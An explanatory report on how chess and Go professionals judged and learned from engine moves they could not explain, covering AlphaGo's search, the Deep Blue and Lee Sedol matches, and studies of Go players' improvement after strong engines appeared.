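# How Chess and Go Experts Respond to Engine Moves They Cannot Explain

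## What a Go or chess engine shows its user

Chess and Go engines are computer programs that play the games and recommend moves. The best chess engines surpassed every human player in the years after 1997, and the best Go engines did so around 2017. Professionals in both games now study with them. Given a position, an engine returns a move and a numerical evaluation of the position, but no reason for the move.

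A strong player who consults an engine has to decide whether to act on advice she knows is good but cannot explain. Chess and Go players have been making that decision for years, with their results at stake and their moves on record, so the two games provide some of the best evidence on how experts respond to good advice that comes without reasons.

### The two games

Chess uses an 8-by-8 board. Each side has sixteen pieces of six kinds, and each kind moves differently. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the king cannot escape. Draws are common between strong players. The pawn is the weakest piece, and players measure the value of other pieces in pawns, with a knight worth about three and a rook about five.

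In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player removes any opposing group they completely surround. At the end, each player scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, gets compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. A weaker player may begin with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Play in the corners tends to follow established sequences, called joseki, which serious players memorize.

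*How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (Christof Koch, Scientific American, 2016) gives the number of legal moves in a typical position as about 35 for chess and 250 for Go. Neither a person nor a program can follow every line to the end of the game, so both have to choose which moves to consider and judge positions without playing them out.

### How a Go engine picks a move

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, divides this work between two neural networks. A neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training on examples.

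The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook whose appendix condenses DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, reports that DeepMind trained this network to predict the expert's next move in about 29 million positions from games on the internet. It learned to do so correctly 57 per cent of the time. So a probability of 0.0001 from AlphaGo's policy network means roughly that one strong human in ten thousand would play there. DeepMind also made a much stronger version by letting the network play against copies of itself. Without any look-ahead, this version won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, while the version trained only on human games won 11 per cent. Yet the version trained only on human games worked better inside the full program. DeepMind guessed that this was because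 it spreads its probability over a wider range of moves, but Plaat still finds the choice to use it surprising.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from AlphaGo's games against itself. Its output runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.02 is one percentage point of win rate.

Search connects the two. AlphaGo runs a large number of simulations, each of which starts at the position on the board and walks down a tree of possible continuations until it arrives somewhere new. There AlphaGo evaluates the position, half by the value network and half by a very fast playout to the end of the game, and adds the result to the average of every move along the path. Then the next simulation starts. At each step on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest total of

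$$Q + c \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it (its "prior"), N is the number of simulations that have gone through it (its "visits"), and N_total is the number that have gone through all the moves available at that point. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look promising or have had few simulations, and the constant c sets the weight of that bonus. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces the rule to Rosin, who introduced it in 2011. Plaat gives AlphaGo's c as 5 and calls that high compared with most Go programs, some of which set it below 0.75 or close to zero. When time runs out, programs in this family play the move with the most visits.

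Suppose that AlphaGo has run 100,000 simulations. The favourite has a prior of 0.3 and has received 60,000 of them, so its bonus is 5 × 0.3 × 316 / 60,001, or about 0.008. Another move has a prior of 0.0001 and has received none. Its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1, which is about 0.16, or eight points of win rate. Because this move has no average yet, the program has to assign it a provisional value. If that value is less than 0.15 below the favourite's, the next simulation goes to this move, which almost no human would play. That one visit halves its bonus. If the positions that follow the move turn out well, its average rises and it receives more simulations. If they turn out badly, the search does not return to it for a long time.

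The neglected move's bonus also grows as the search gets longer. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer searches, assuming the favourite always holds 60 per cent of the visits.

| Simulations so far | Bonus, prior 0.0001, no visits | Bonus, prior 0.3, 60% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.079 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.158 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.003 |

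An engine will hardly ever look at the strange move in a search of a thousand simulations, but almost certainly will in a search of a million. The move it recommends to a user therefore depends on how long it ran and on its settings. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee, at 1 in 10,000, which is the prior in this example.

Later engines also find strange moves in another way. AlphaGo Zero and its successors train without human games. They begin with random play, and their policy network learns from the search's visit counts, so a move the search visits often gets a high prior in the next round of training. Because the prior contains no direct information about human habits, a move that baffles a professional can be the engine's first candidate before it searches at all.

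KataGo, now the engine that many Go players study with, belongs to this later group. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets its constant at 1.1, so the neglected move in the example would get a bonus of only 0.035, and KataGo also marks down moves it has not yet visited. Wu makes up for this during training by adding random noise to the priors and by forcing a minimum number of visits on any move the search has tried once. This was necessary because, in his informal tests, a good but unlikely move often got a bad first evaluation and the search then never came back to it.

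### How chess engines differ

For most of their history, chess engines worked differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, which had no neural network. Its programmers wrote down features of a position that chess players would recognise, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and gave each one a weight. The engine evaluated a position by adding up the weighted features.

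Stockfish applied this sum to the positions at the ends of many lines. It then passed the values back up the tree as if each side always picked its best reply, skipping any branch that could no longer change the result. It searched about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero, DeepMind's neural-network program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, beat Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions a second.

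A person can read every term in the older design's sum, but the terms only partly explain a move, because the score belongs to a position many moves away, at the end of the line the search selected. A user who took the sum apart might learn that White's king is safer in that later position, but would still have to work out why Black could not avoid it. A neural network has no such readable terms. Koch's Scientific American column contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine of the 1990s. Programmers could add explicit rules to Deep Blue, while everything AlphaGo had learned was implicit in the weights of its networks.

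### What appears on the screen

A chess player who opens an engine sees its preferred move, an evaluation and a line of expected play. The evaluation is usually in pawns, so +0.50 means White is better by about half a pawn, and −3.00 means Black is winning by about the value of a knight. The program usually lists a few alternatives, each with its own evaluation.

A Go player sees much the same information, but with a win rate instead of an evaluation in pawns. KataGo also estimates the final score. The Docs.rs documentation for *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, a package that lets other software communicate with KataGo, lists the values returned for each candidate move, including the number of visits, the win rate, the score lead and its spread, the prior, and a few similar quantities. Broadcasters also show spectators some of this information, using a bar that fills with black or white according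 to the win rate, with the predicted margin beside it.

A Go engine's win percentage and its point estimate can disagree. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. In Koch's example, it would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent chance of winning by fifty. People judge who is ahead by counting points, so such choices looked slack to them. In a 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, who writes about games, the American Go teacher Nate Morse credited the point estimate with making KataGo more useful for study than any engine before it. But players disagree about what the estimate measures, and they argued over it in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19. One of them held that a user who wants to know which move is easiest for an engine to handle against another engine should ignore the score and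 read the percentage.

The value network learns from games that the program played against itself, so a win rate of 60 per cent estimates how often a player at the program's level would win from this position. A human who has to find the next twenty moves alone may do much worse.

A Go teacher recommending a move might call the stones on the left heavy, meaning clumsy and hard to give up, or might point to *aji*, the latent possibilities in stones that look dead. An engine's display shows no such reasons. The closest it comes is the expected continuation, which is sometimes enough. If the line shows that declining a sacrifice loses the queen, the player can understand the move. In other cases the line runs for a dozen quiet moves and stops at a position that the engine rates slightly higher than the alternatives, and the display shows only another number to indicate why that position is better.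 In this report, an unexplained move is a recommendation of this second kind, for which the engine gives no reason and the expert cannot at first supply one.

Players can at least test their theories against the engine's evaluation, though they have to come up with the theories themselves. Morse described doing this with KataGo. He forms a theory that a certain exchange would gain half a point, plays it out on the screen, and finds that it loses three. "I wonder why that is," he went on, and thought about it further.

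### Which engines players could use, and when

A player can explore such questions only with a program she can run, and the makers of several famous programs never released them. DeepMind published AlphaGo's match games and fifty games it played against itself. Notes from the University of Alberta also list a teaching site that gives AlphaGo's estimate of Black's winning chances after ten million simulations. But DeepMind did not release AlphaGo itself or AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced that October in *AlphaGo Zero*. The published papers were detailed enough for outsiders to rebuild the method. Leela, an older Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, became the basis of Leela Zero, for which volunteers donated the computing time. Leela Chess Zero applied the same approach to chess.

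| Date | Engine | Event | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue (chess) | Beats world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½, at 200 million positions a second | None; IBM soon retired it |
| October 2015 to May 2017 | AlphaGo (Go) | Beats Fan Hui 5–0, Lee Sedol 4–1 and Ke Jie 3–0 | Game records, later a teaching site |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (Go) | Learns without human games; beats an earlier AlphaGo 100–0 | Paper |
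| Late 2017 | Leela Zero (Go) | Volunteers rebuild AlphaGo Zero | Free program |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish | Paper and sample games |
| 2018 | Leela Chess Zero (chess) | Volunteers rebuild AlphaZero for chess | Free program |
| 2019 | KataGo (Go) | Matches top open engines with about a fiftieth of the computation | Free program, with point estimates |
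| September 2020 | Stockfish 12 (chess) | Adds a small neural network to the traditional fast search | Free program |

The first free Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's method came out more than a year and a half after Lee's defeat. Until then, most professionals could copy AlphaGo's moves but could not check what would have happened after a different one.

### Playing, trusting and understanding a move

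An expert who "accepts" an engine's move may play it, trust it, or understand it, and in practice she may do one without the others. She adopts the move if she plays it or prepares it for a serious game, whatever she thinks of it. She trusts it if she believes it is good because the engine recommends it. She understands it if she could find good moves of the same kind in new positions without the engine.

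In an interview, Morse discussed a match in which Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player in the world, took two handicap stones against KataGo and won two games out of three. In the second game, Shin played a long and notoriously difficult joseki in one corner without error because, according to Morse, he had memorised KataGo's answers beforehand. He evidently trusted the engine's moves, but the game doesn't show whether he could have found them in a corner arranged a little differently.

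Amateur Go players below dan level (the advanced grades) often trust engine moves they do not understand. Morse finds them far too confident that a move is right once KataGo's analysis supports it. Shin has trusted KataGo enough to memorize its lines, but in commentary on his own championship games he has also called one of its recommendations an error and preferred another move.

A player can also believe that a move is best and still not play it. In Morse's reading of the third game, Shin knowingly gave up some of his lead to keep the position simple. He won by 11.5 points after leading by about 18. A player with that attitude will pass over an engine's first choice when it leads to a fight they would rather avoid.

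Researchers need different evidence to study which moves players choose, whether they trust the engine, and whether they understand its moves. Game records show the moves, and the usual measure is the match rate, the share of a player's moves that equal the engine's first choice. A high match rate does not show whether she believed in the moves or could explain them, and she would have found some of them without an engine. To study trust, researchers need to see which move a player commits to when the engine's choice differs from her own. To test understanding, they need to give her a position she has not seen before, without the engine.

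## How experts first judged AlphaGo's and Deep Blue's strange moves

The first engines to beat the best humans were not for sale, so professionals saw their moves in public matches. Commentators had to judge each move as it was played, without an equally strong engine to consult, and reporters wrote down what they said. Garry Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue in 1997 and Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo in 2016 are unusually well documented.

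### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov, then the world chess champion, had beaten Deep Blue in 1996 and won the first game of the 1997 rematch. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue made an odd rook move. *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a Chess.com article, attributes it to a bug that left the program unable to choose a move.

In the second game, on 4 May, Deep Blue had White and slowly pressed Kasparov back until, at move 36, it could win two pawns with its queen. Programs of the 1990s strongly favored winning material. The chess writer Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, explains that Kasparov had left the pawns as bait: if Deep Blue took them, he could push his e-pawn and activate his pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then blocked the e-pawn by putting its bishop on e4. Kasparov could only wait, and he resigned at move 45.

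The grandmaster John Nunn, who annotated the game that year, explained the moves in much the same way. He found them remarkable for a computer because two commercial programs, Fritz and Hiarcs, quickly chose to take the pawns. A grandmaster could therefore explain both moves, but Kasparov could not explain how a machine had come to play them.

In *A new era*, a book from Kasparov's camp, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that after game 2 his team entered several positions into their own computers to see whether these would choose the same moves. Meanwhile, the team noticed two inconsistencies. Deep Blue had spent three or four minutes on each move until the 35th of game 2, which took fifteen. It had also played for material in game 1 but not in game 2, where its positional play was beyond most grandmasters. The team grew suspicious, although Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich admit that they had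 no solid evidence and that IBM might have concealed the program's new abilities in game 1. The suspicion still made it hard for Kasparov to concentrate on preparing for game 3.

Kasparov later hinted that a hidden human had picked the most damaging moves, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. He also asked IBM for the logs of the computer's calculations. IBM replied that its staff had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. It refused him a rematch, and *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, published by The Conversation, reports that the company released the detailed logs only after decommissioning the machine.

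The argument continued in 2015 in the comments under Silver's article. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked with the IBM team, wrote that the logs showed every move as the computer's preferred line just before the computer played it. He added that IBM had given him copies in 1997 and had been slow to publish them only because hardly anyone cared. Another reader replied that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only a demonstration on the same machine with the same settings, which IBM had made impossible, would have settled the matter.

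Stronger engines later allowed a better test of Deep Blue's moves. Silver reports that the top programs of 2015 all chose 36.axb5. One of them, Komodo 8, scored it at +0.84 and scored the queen move that Nunn had called wrong about the same, at +0.97, provided White followed it with the bishop move and left the pawns alone. The American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan had called Deep Blue's play "incredibly refined" in 2001, but it turned out to be one of two good ways to keep the advantage, and ordinary software could find both. Kasparov withdrew his accusation in 2016, after much analysis of his own.

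Kasparov's suspicion rested on a belief about what computers could not do that was out of date by May 1997. *Some questions after move 37* (2016), a blog post written two days after AlphaGo's most famous move, observes that nobody could sensibly have made the same accusation against DeepMind. Deep Blue's moves raised suspicion because a strong human might have played them, whereas no human would have suggested move 37.

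### What professionals expected of AlphaGo

Lee had won 18 world titles and held the top professional rank, 9-dan. Before the match, he and his colleagues could judge AlphaGo only by its five wins against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan, in October 2015. In Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, a Korean player recalls that professionals reviewed those games and put AlphaGo at about 5-dan. Lee thought it would need a handicap of two or more stones to play him evenly, which was at least as large as the handicap he had said would be enough for him against a perfect player. He expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1.

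Hajin Lee, a Go professional and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, was less sure and gave the two sides equal chances, according to the Wikipedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo had also kept training for months after the Fan Hui games.

AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March 2016. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, an eyewitness account in Scientific American, describes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passing his phone to Google executives about three hours into the game. They smiled, while the experts commenting for the public still could not tell who was ahead. Unlike DeepMind's staff, the commentators did not have the program's estimate of its chances.

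Even then, other top players did not assume they would lose. Ke Jie, the young Chinese champion, gave himself a 60 to 70 per cent chance of beating the program, according to a Chinese news report of 10 March cited by Asia Pacific Memo.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on 10 March. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. Players use shoulder hits to limit an area before the opponent can build it up, usually against a stone on the third line from the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo played on the fifth.

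Go teachers advised against shoulder hits on the fifth line because of the territory they give the defender, who answers by pushing along under the attacking stones. Each push along the third line secures two points between the defender's stone and the edge, while each push along the fourth line secures three. Most players thought three points per push was too much to give up for influence over the centre, which may never turn into points.

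*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) and the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun both report that commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. One of them was the American 9-dan Michael Redmond, who was relaying the game on a demonstration board. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that he moved the stone without thinking to the point where he "knew" it should be. That day, a poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, passed on a report that one of AlphaGo's moves had made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh, though it is unclear which move they meant. Lee himself spent more than ten minutes of his two hours on his reply to move 37.

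Fan Hui came to accept the move sooner than most and called it strange but beautiful, according to Haikara, a writer at the University of Toronto. He had lost to AlphaGo five times and then played against it for months to help DeepMind prepare, so he had seen its odd moves work more often than any other professional.

The other experts changed their opinions slowly during the game. Around move 150, the Korean 9-dan Myungwan Kim, commenting for the American Go Association, could find no error by Lee except perhaps his failure to start a fight at the top. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident from the midpoint. The American Go E-Journal reported that the professionals could not tell at that stage which player was ahead. Lee resigned when he was a few points behind.

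That evening Lee said he was speechless and had never felt that he was leading. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) quotes him as saying that AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game". In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a blog that collected the commentators' verdicts after each game, Redmond praised the great beauty of the opening. The Korean 9-dan Yoo Changhyuk blamed the loss on mistakes that Lee had made when short of time. Neither commentator said that move 37 had won the game. Ten years later Hassabis called it decisive, because about a hundred moves after it was played, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

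A few people did look for reasons at once. On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, linked move 37 to two earlier moves that broke with custom. At move 13 AlphaGo had left the bottom of the board without the extension that professionals always play there, and at move 15 it had made a forcing move that they usually save for much later. Kierulf argued that move 37, a shoulder hit, made these early stones work together, and that Black even ended up with ten points at the bottom. This explains the move, but he found the explanation after AlphaGo had won. A check that did not depend on the result came only in 2019, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran KataGo on the game. KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move.

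### What "1 in 10,000" estimates

Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 helped make move 37 famous. It is the policy network's estimate of the chance that a strong online player would choose the move, not a count of how often people had played it in that position. The estimate was not specific to Lee, who had two hours on his clock.

About 325 crossings were empty at move 37, so a player who placed a stone at random would choose this one about once in 325 tries, some thirty times as often as the network predicted for an expert. The network had therefore learned that people avoid the move, not just that they seldom play it. It is hard to know how accurate the network is for such rare moves, because someone would have to collect many moves it rated equally unlikely and count how often humans choose them.

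The number also doesn't measure how good a move is. A blunder no expert would make and a strong move no expert has thought of can both be given 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same figure for another move in the match, which a human played.

### Move 78 and AlphaGo's collapse

AlphaGo won game 3 as well, and with it the match. The Korean 8-dan Lee Hyunwook said that it had played almost perfectly.

Game 4 followed on 13 March. Since game 2, Lee had been trying to take territory early and then invade the large area that AlphaGo built in exchange. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79, followed with more weak moves, and resigned after move 180.

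Redmond called the wedge brilliant that day and said it had enabled Lee to win. Gu Li reportedly called it divine. But a reply in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), posted the same morning, already noted that Kim and his fellow commentator could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Redmond kept studying the move overnight. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by Monday he had concluded it did not work, although it had somehow drawn a fatal mistake from AlphaGo. Later analysis with KataGo supports his conclusion, since in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) KataGo keeps a comfortable lead in the play that follows the wedge.

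The move's reputation has hardly changed. Korean newspapers still call it the "divine move", ten years after one of the match's commentators decided that it was unsound. It was a very good practical choice against AlphaGo that day, and it won the game. But if AlphaGo had found the right answer, the move would probably be remembered as a desperate try in a lost game.

DeepMind's engineers could not make sense of AlphaGo's replies either. David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the team's plans for the next day so they could search the program for bugs, and according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), they found none. The engineers told NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) that they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses, so they had little chance of judging the moves by eye. A poster in the forum thread on the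 wedge noticed that AlphaGo had taken longer than usual over move 87, eight moves after the mistake, which would fit a sudden drop in its evaluation at that point.

AlphaGo's weak moves in game 4 were as unlike normal professional play as move 37 in game 2. Anyone who had learned from game 2 to assume that AlphaGo's surprising moves were better than they looked would have misjudged the ones in game 4.

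After game 4, Lee said he had found weaknesses in AlphaGo (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). Three days earlier, he had said he could not find any.

### Game 5, with the win rate in hand

The commentators faced the same problem two days later, in game 5. AlphaGo, now White, started a fight at move 48 that Redmond compared to the mistake in game 4. Ten moves later it made an exchange that killed its own group. That evening, a summary from Google, which owned the program, said that an early move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new one.

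Fan Hui could settle the question because he had AlphaGo's internal numbers. In *Game 5* (Fan, 2016), his commentary for DeepMind, he reports that the win rate barely moved when the group died, whereas in game 4 the program had been confused. He calls the exchange foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move. But White was not behind on the whole board, and the dead stones spoiled Black's best answer to White's next big move at the bottom. AlphaGo's win rate rose from 56 per cent at move 26 to above 70 per cent by move 68. This fits a program that ignores the margin of victory.

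Lee naturally concluded from the board that he had just gained a great deal. Fan thinks Lee then played safe at move 79 because he felt ahead, when in nine games out of ten he would have pushed out into the centre. One move later, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was 76 per cent, and Lee resigned at move 280.

Other moves in the same game seemed strange only briefly. Fan writes that nobody had thought of White's jump at move 40, but everyone agreed it was right once they saw it. He explains that it loosely joined White's groups on the two sides of the board and restrained Black at the top. The Chinese veteran Nie Weiping explained another of AlphaGo's judgements by mentally removing four stones of each colour, which showed that Black's remaining stones were inefficiently placed. Professionals changed their minds for reasons they could state and check, without relying on a win rate or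 the final score.

### What strangeness could show

When a program plays a move that experts find strange, the move alone does not show who is right, so observers have to rely on how strong they think the program is. Before the match, professionals rated AlphaGo well below Lee Sedol, so they reasonably took move 37 for an error.

AlphaGo's victory in game 2 should have changed commentators' opinions of move 37 only slightly. Suppose AlphaGo would win 90 per cent of the time if the move was good and 75 per cent of the time if it was poor. The win then multiplies the odds that the move was good by 90/75, or 1.2. A commentator who had put the chance that it was good at 50 per cent would raise it to about 55.

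The match results were much better evidence of AlphaGo's general strength than of the quality of any one move. A player who expects to win 4–1 gives himself about an 80 per cent chance in each game, and should lose three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). That estimate was untenable after game 3, so experts lost their main reason for calling an odd move a mistake. I think the results changed most minds about move 37 by improving the program's reputation, since few of the recorded reactions mention the move's effect on the board.

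After game 4, Song Taegon, another Korean 9-dan, said people were rethinking moves they had regarded as bad. Players can become willing to consider such moves without knowing why any of them is good.

### Sixty online games and the Ke Jie match

Lee's one win left open the possibility that AlphaGo had a weakness a prepared opponent could exploit, and Ke Jie had not yet played it. In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries by Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another Chinese 9-dan, on all five games. The commentaries included AlphaGo's assessments during play and, according to the American Go E-Journal (2016), also covered three games the program had played against itself. Professionals could now study the strange moves at leisure, but they still could not play against the program.

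Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an unknown account using the names Magister and Master played 60 games on two Asian Go servers against many of the world's best professionals, including Ke Jie. It won all 60, and DeepMind then announced that it was a new version of AlphaGo. Players had less than a minute for most moves, which favours a computer. Even so, if the professionals had had a 5 per cent chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 less than one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

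By April 2017, the tone of professionals' comments had changed. Google DeepMind (2017) quoted two world champions. Shi Yue said that AlphaGo's level was far above what players had expected, and Zhou said that no move was impossible any more and that everyone was trying previously untried styles. DeepMind chose these quotes to announce its next match, so the selection probably favours enthusiastic comments.

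AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in that match, held in Wuzhen in May 2017. Fourteen months earlier, Ke had rated himself the favourite. According to Fortune (2017), he now told reporters that the AlphaGo of 2016 had played quite like a human, but that this one played "like the God of Go". He added that he would not compete against an AI again.

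## How much Go professionals improved after AlphaGo

By the spring of 2017, professionals were saying that AlphaGo had changed how they saw Go. A player can change her opinions, and even her openings, without playing any better, so several researchers used a strong engine to measure the quality of play in thousands of professional games. They graded each human move against the engine's own choice and looked for the date when the grades began to rise.

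Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined improvement among Korean professionals in the years around Lee Sedol's defeat. Two of them then worked with two other researchers on *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which goes back to 1950. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, concentrates on openings just before and after the public could first run a strong program.

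| Study | Games | Moves graded | Grading engine | Part of the game | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, 2021 | Korean professionals, January 2014 to March 2020 | 1.36 million | Leela Zero | Whole game | AlphaGo's win over Lee (March 2016), then Leela Zero (October 2017) |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | Professional games, 1950 to 2021 | 5.86 million | KataGo | First 60 moves | AlphaGo and the engines of 2016–17, taken together |
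| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | Major professional games, 2015 to 2019 | 749,190 | Leela Zero | First 30 moves, with a side analysis up to move 180 | Leela's update of February 2017 |

### Grading a human move

The 2023 study gives every move a Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

Both W's are KataGo's win rates, in per cent, for the player about to move. The first is her win rate if she plays KataGo's choice, and the second is her win rate after the move she actually played. Suppose Black would have a 54 per cent win rate after KataGo's move but plays a different move that leaves her at 51. Her move scores 100 − (54 − 51) = 97. A bad mistake that left her at 39 per cent would score 85. If she plays KataGo's move she scores 100, whether she worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

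The other two studies use the same quantity in different forms. The 2021 paper reports only the part in brackets and calls it the Human-AI Gap, so the moves above have gaps of 3 and 15 percentage points. Choi and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the gap and average it over a player's first fifteen moves.

This measure carries more information than the match rate, which would count the 51 per cent move and the 39 per cent move as equal misses. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an early version of the 2021 study, makes that argument and also tries the measure on a professional game in which one player had secretly used an engine. The measure detected the cheating, which suggests that it is sensitive, but also that a player can get a high grade simply by relaying an engine's recommendations.

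### Sixty-six flat years and a rise

Shin and colleagues graded 5.8 million moves by having KataGo analyze 10,000 continuations for each one, or 58 billion in all. They then estimated how much the quality of play in each year differed from 1950, adjusting for each player's own average. Without this adjustment, the measured quality could have risen only because a few strong players appeared more often in later records.

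The researchers had expected gradual improvement over the decades, but they found very little until 2016 and then a clear climb after the events of 2016 and 2017. Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best*, a news account of the study, reports yearly index values between about −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and above 0.7 afterwards. These must actually be differences from the 1950 level, because an index that starts at 100 and loses a few points per move cannot be near zero.

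In a second calculation, which compares all moves before and after the arrival of strong engines and controls for the player and the move number, the familiar kind of move improved by 0.598 percentage points. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a Go teacher and tournament player writing as tuesdaybornwhale, gives a way to convert this into points on the board. On an empty board, the author's home computer gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning when komi is 7.5 and 44 per cent when it is 6.5, so one point on the board is worth about 16 percentage points of win rate at the start of a game. A player who does 0.6 percentage points better on each of her first thirty moves gains about 18 percentage points, or a little more than one point on the board. One point can decide a professional game, but here both players had improved by about the same amount.

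The quality of professionals' first ten moves rose slightly in the 1980s and then fell back. Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals may have found better openings in that decade and dropped them because nobody could tell how good they were. This would fit the problem of unexplained moves, since players without an engine had neither an explanation for why an opening was good nor an evaluation showing that it was.

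Popular accounts have overstated the improvement. The essayist Karlsson wrote that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. Karlsson added a correction after a reader pointed out that the band around the line in the graph behind this claim shows the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of players. The essay also gives "about 40 percent" as a share of the improvement, but in the paper that figure is the share of all human moves in the data that matched KataGo's first choice.

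### The novelty index

Shin and colleagues argue that players improved partly because they became more willing to try new things. To measure this willingness, they borrowed an idea from chess and found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50, and one that becomes new at move 20 scores 40.

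The index of how early a game departs from all previously recorded games fell for decades. This decline would be expected because the stock of recorded games grows every year, so a new game has to run longer before it differs from all of them. The index then rose sharply after 2016–17, when professionals began to depart from known sequences earlier.

The regression that produced the figure of 0.598 also links novelty to move quality. Before strong engines, a novel move scored 0.608 lower than a familiar one by the same player at the same point of the game. Afterwards novel moves improved by 0.515 more than familiar ones, for a total gain of about 1.11, which left them 0.09 behind. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves had come to contribute more than known ones to good decisions. That is correct for the gain, but on these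 figures the average novel move was still very slightly worse than a familiar one.

The paper's title gives novelty a bigger role than these numbers support. Each game has only one novel move by this definition. Over sixty moves, the 59 familiar ones improve by an average of 0.598 points each, or about 35 points together, while the novel one adds 1.11, roughly 3 per cent of the total gain. If novelty raised the quality of play, it did so mostly indirectly, perhaps because players who had stopped trusting tradition chose better ordinary moves too. Shin and colleagues leave it to future research to establish whether engines raised novelty and novelty then raised quality.

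### Watching AlphaGo and running an engine

The 2021 study examines which kind of access to AI helped players. They had only AlphaGo's moves to study until October 2017, when Leela Zero came out and let them analyse any position themselves.

The Korean professionals' average gap to Leela Zero was 3.52 percentage points a move over the whole period. It shrank only slightly in the nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee, then fell markedly in the earlier part of the game after Leela Zero's release. The monthly estimates for players with access to engines mostly became distinguishable from the starting level only after the release.

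Shin, Kim and Kim used South Korea's conscription as a natural experiment. Korean men serve for 18 to 24 months before the age of 29. While serving, players live on base, get short leave every other month, and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine. The researchers used service records to compare players who spent at least six months under these conditions with those who didn't. The soldiers' gap stayed flat except in one month in 2018, while the other players' gap fell.

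Professionals serving as soldiers are the closest thing in the literature to a comparison group without engines, and their results are what one would expect if engines caused the gain. But soldiers lose much more than access to an engine. They can play in a tournament at most once a month, and they miss practice and conversation with other professionals. They also play few games, so their monthly averages are noisy and a modest improvement could go undetected.

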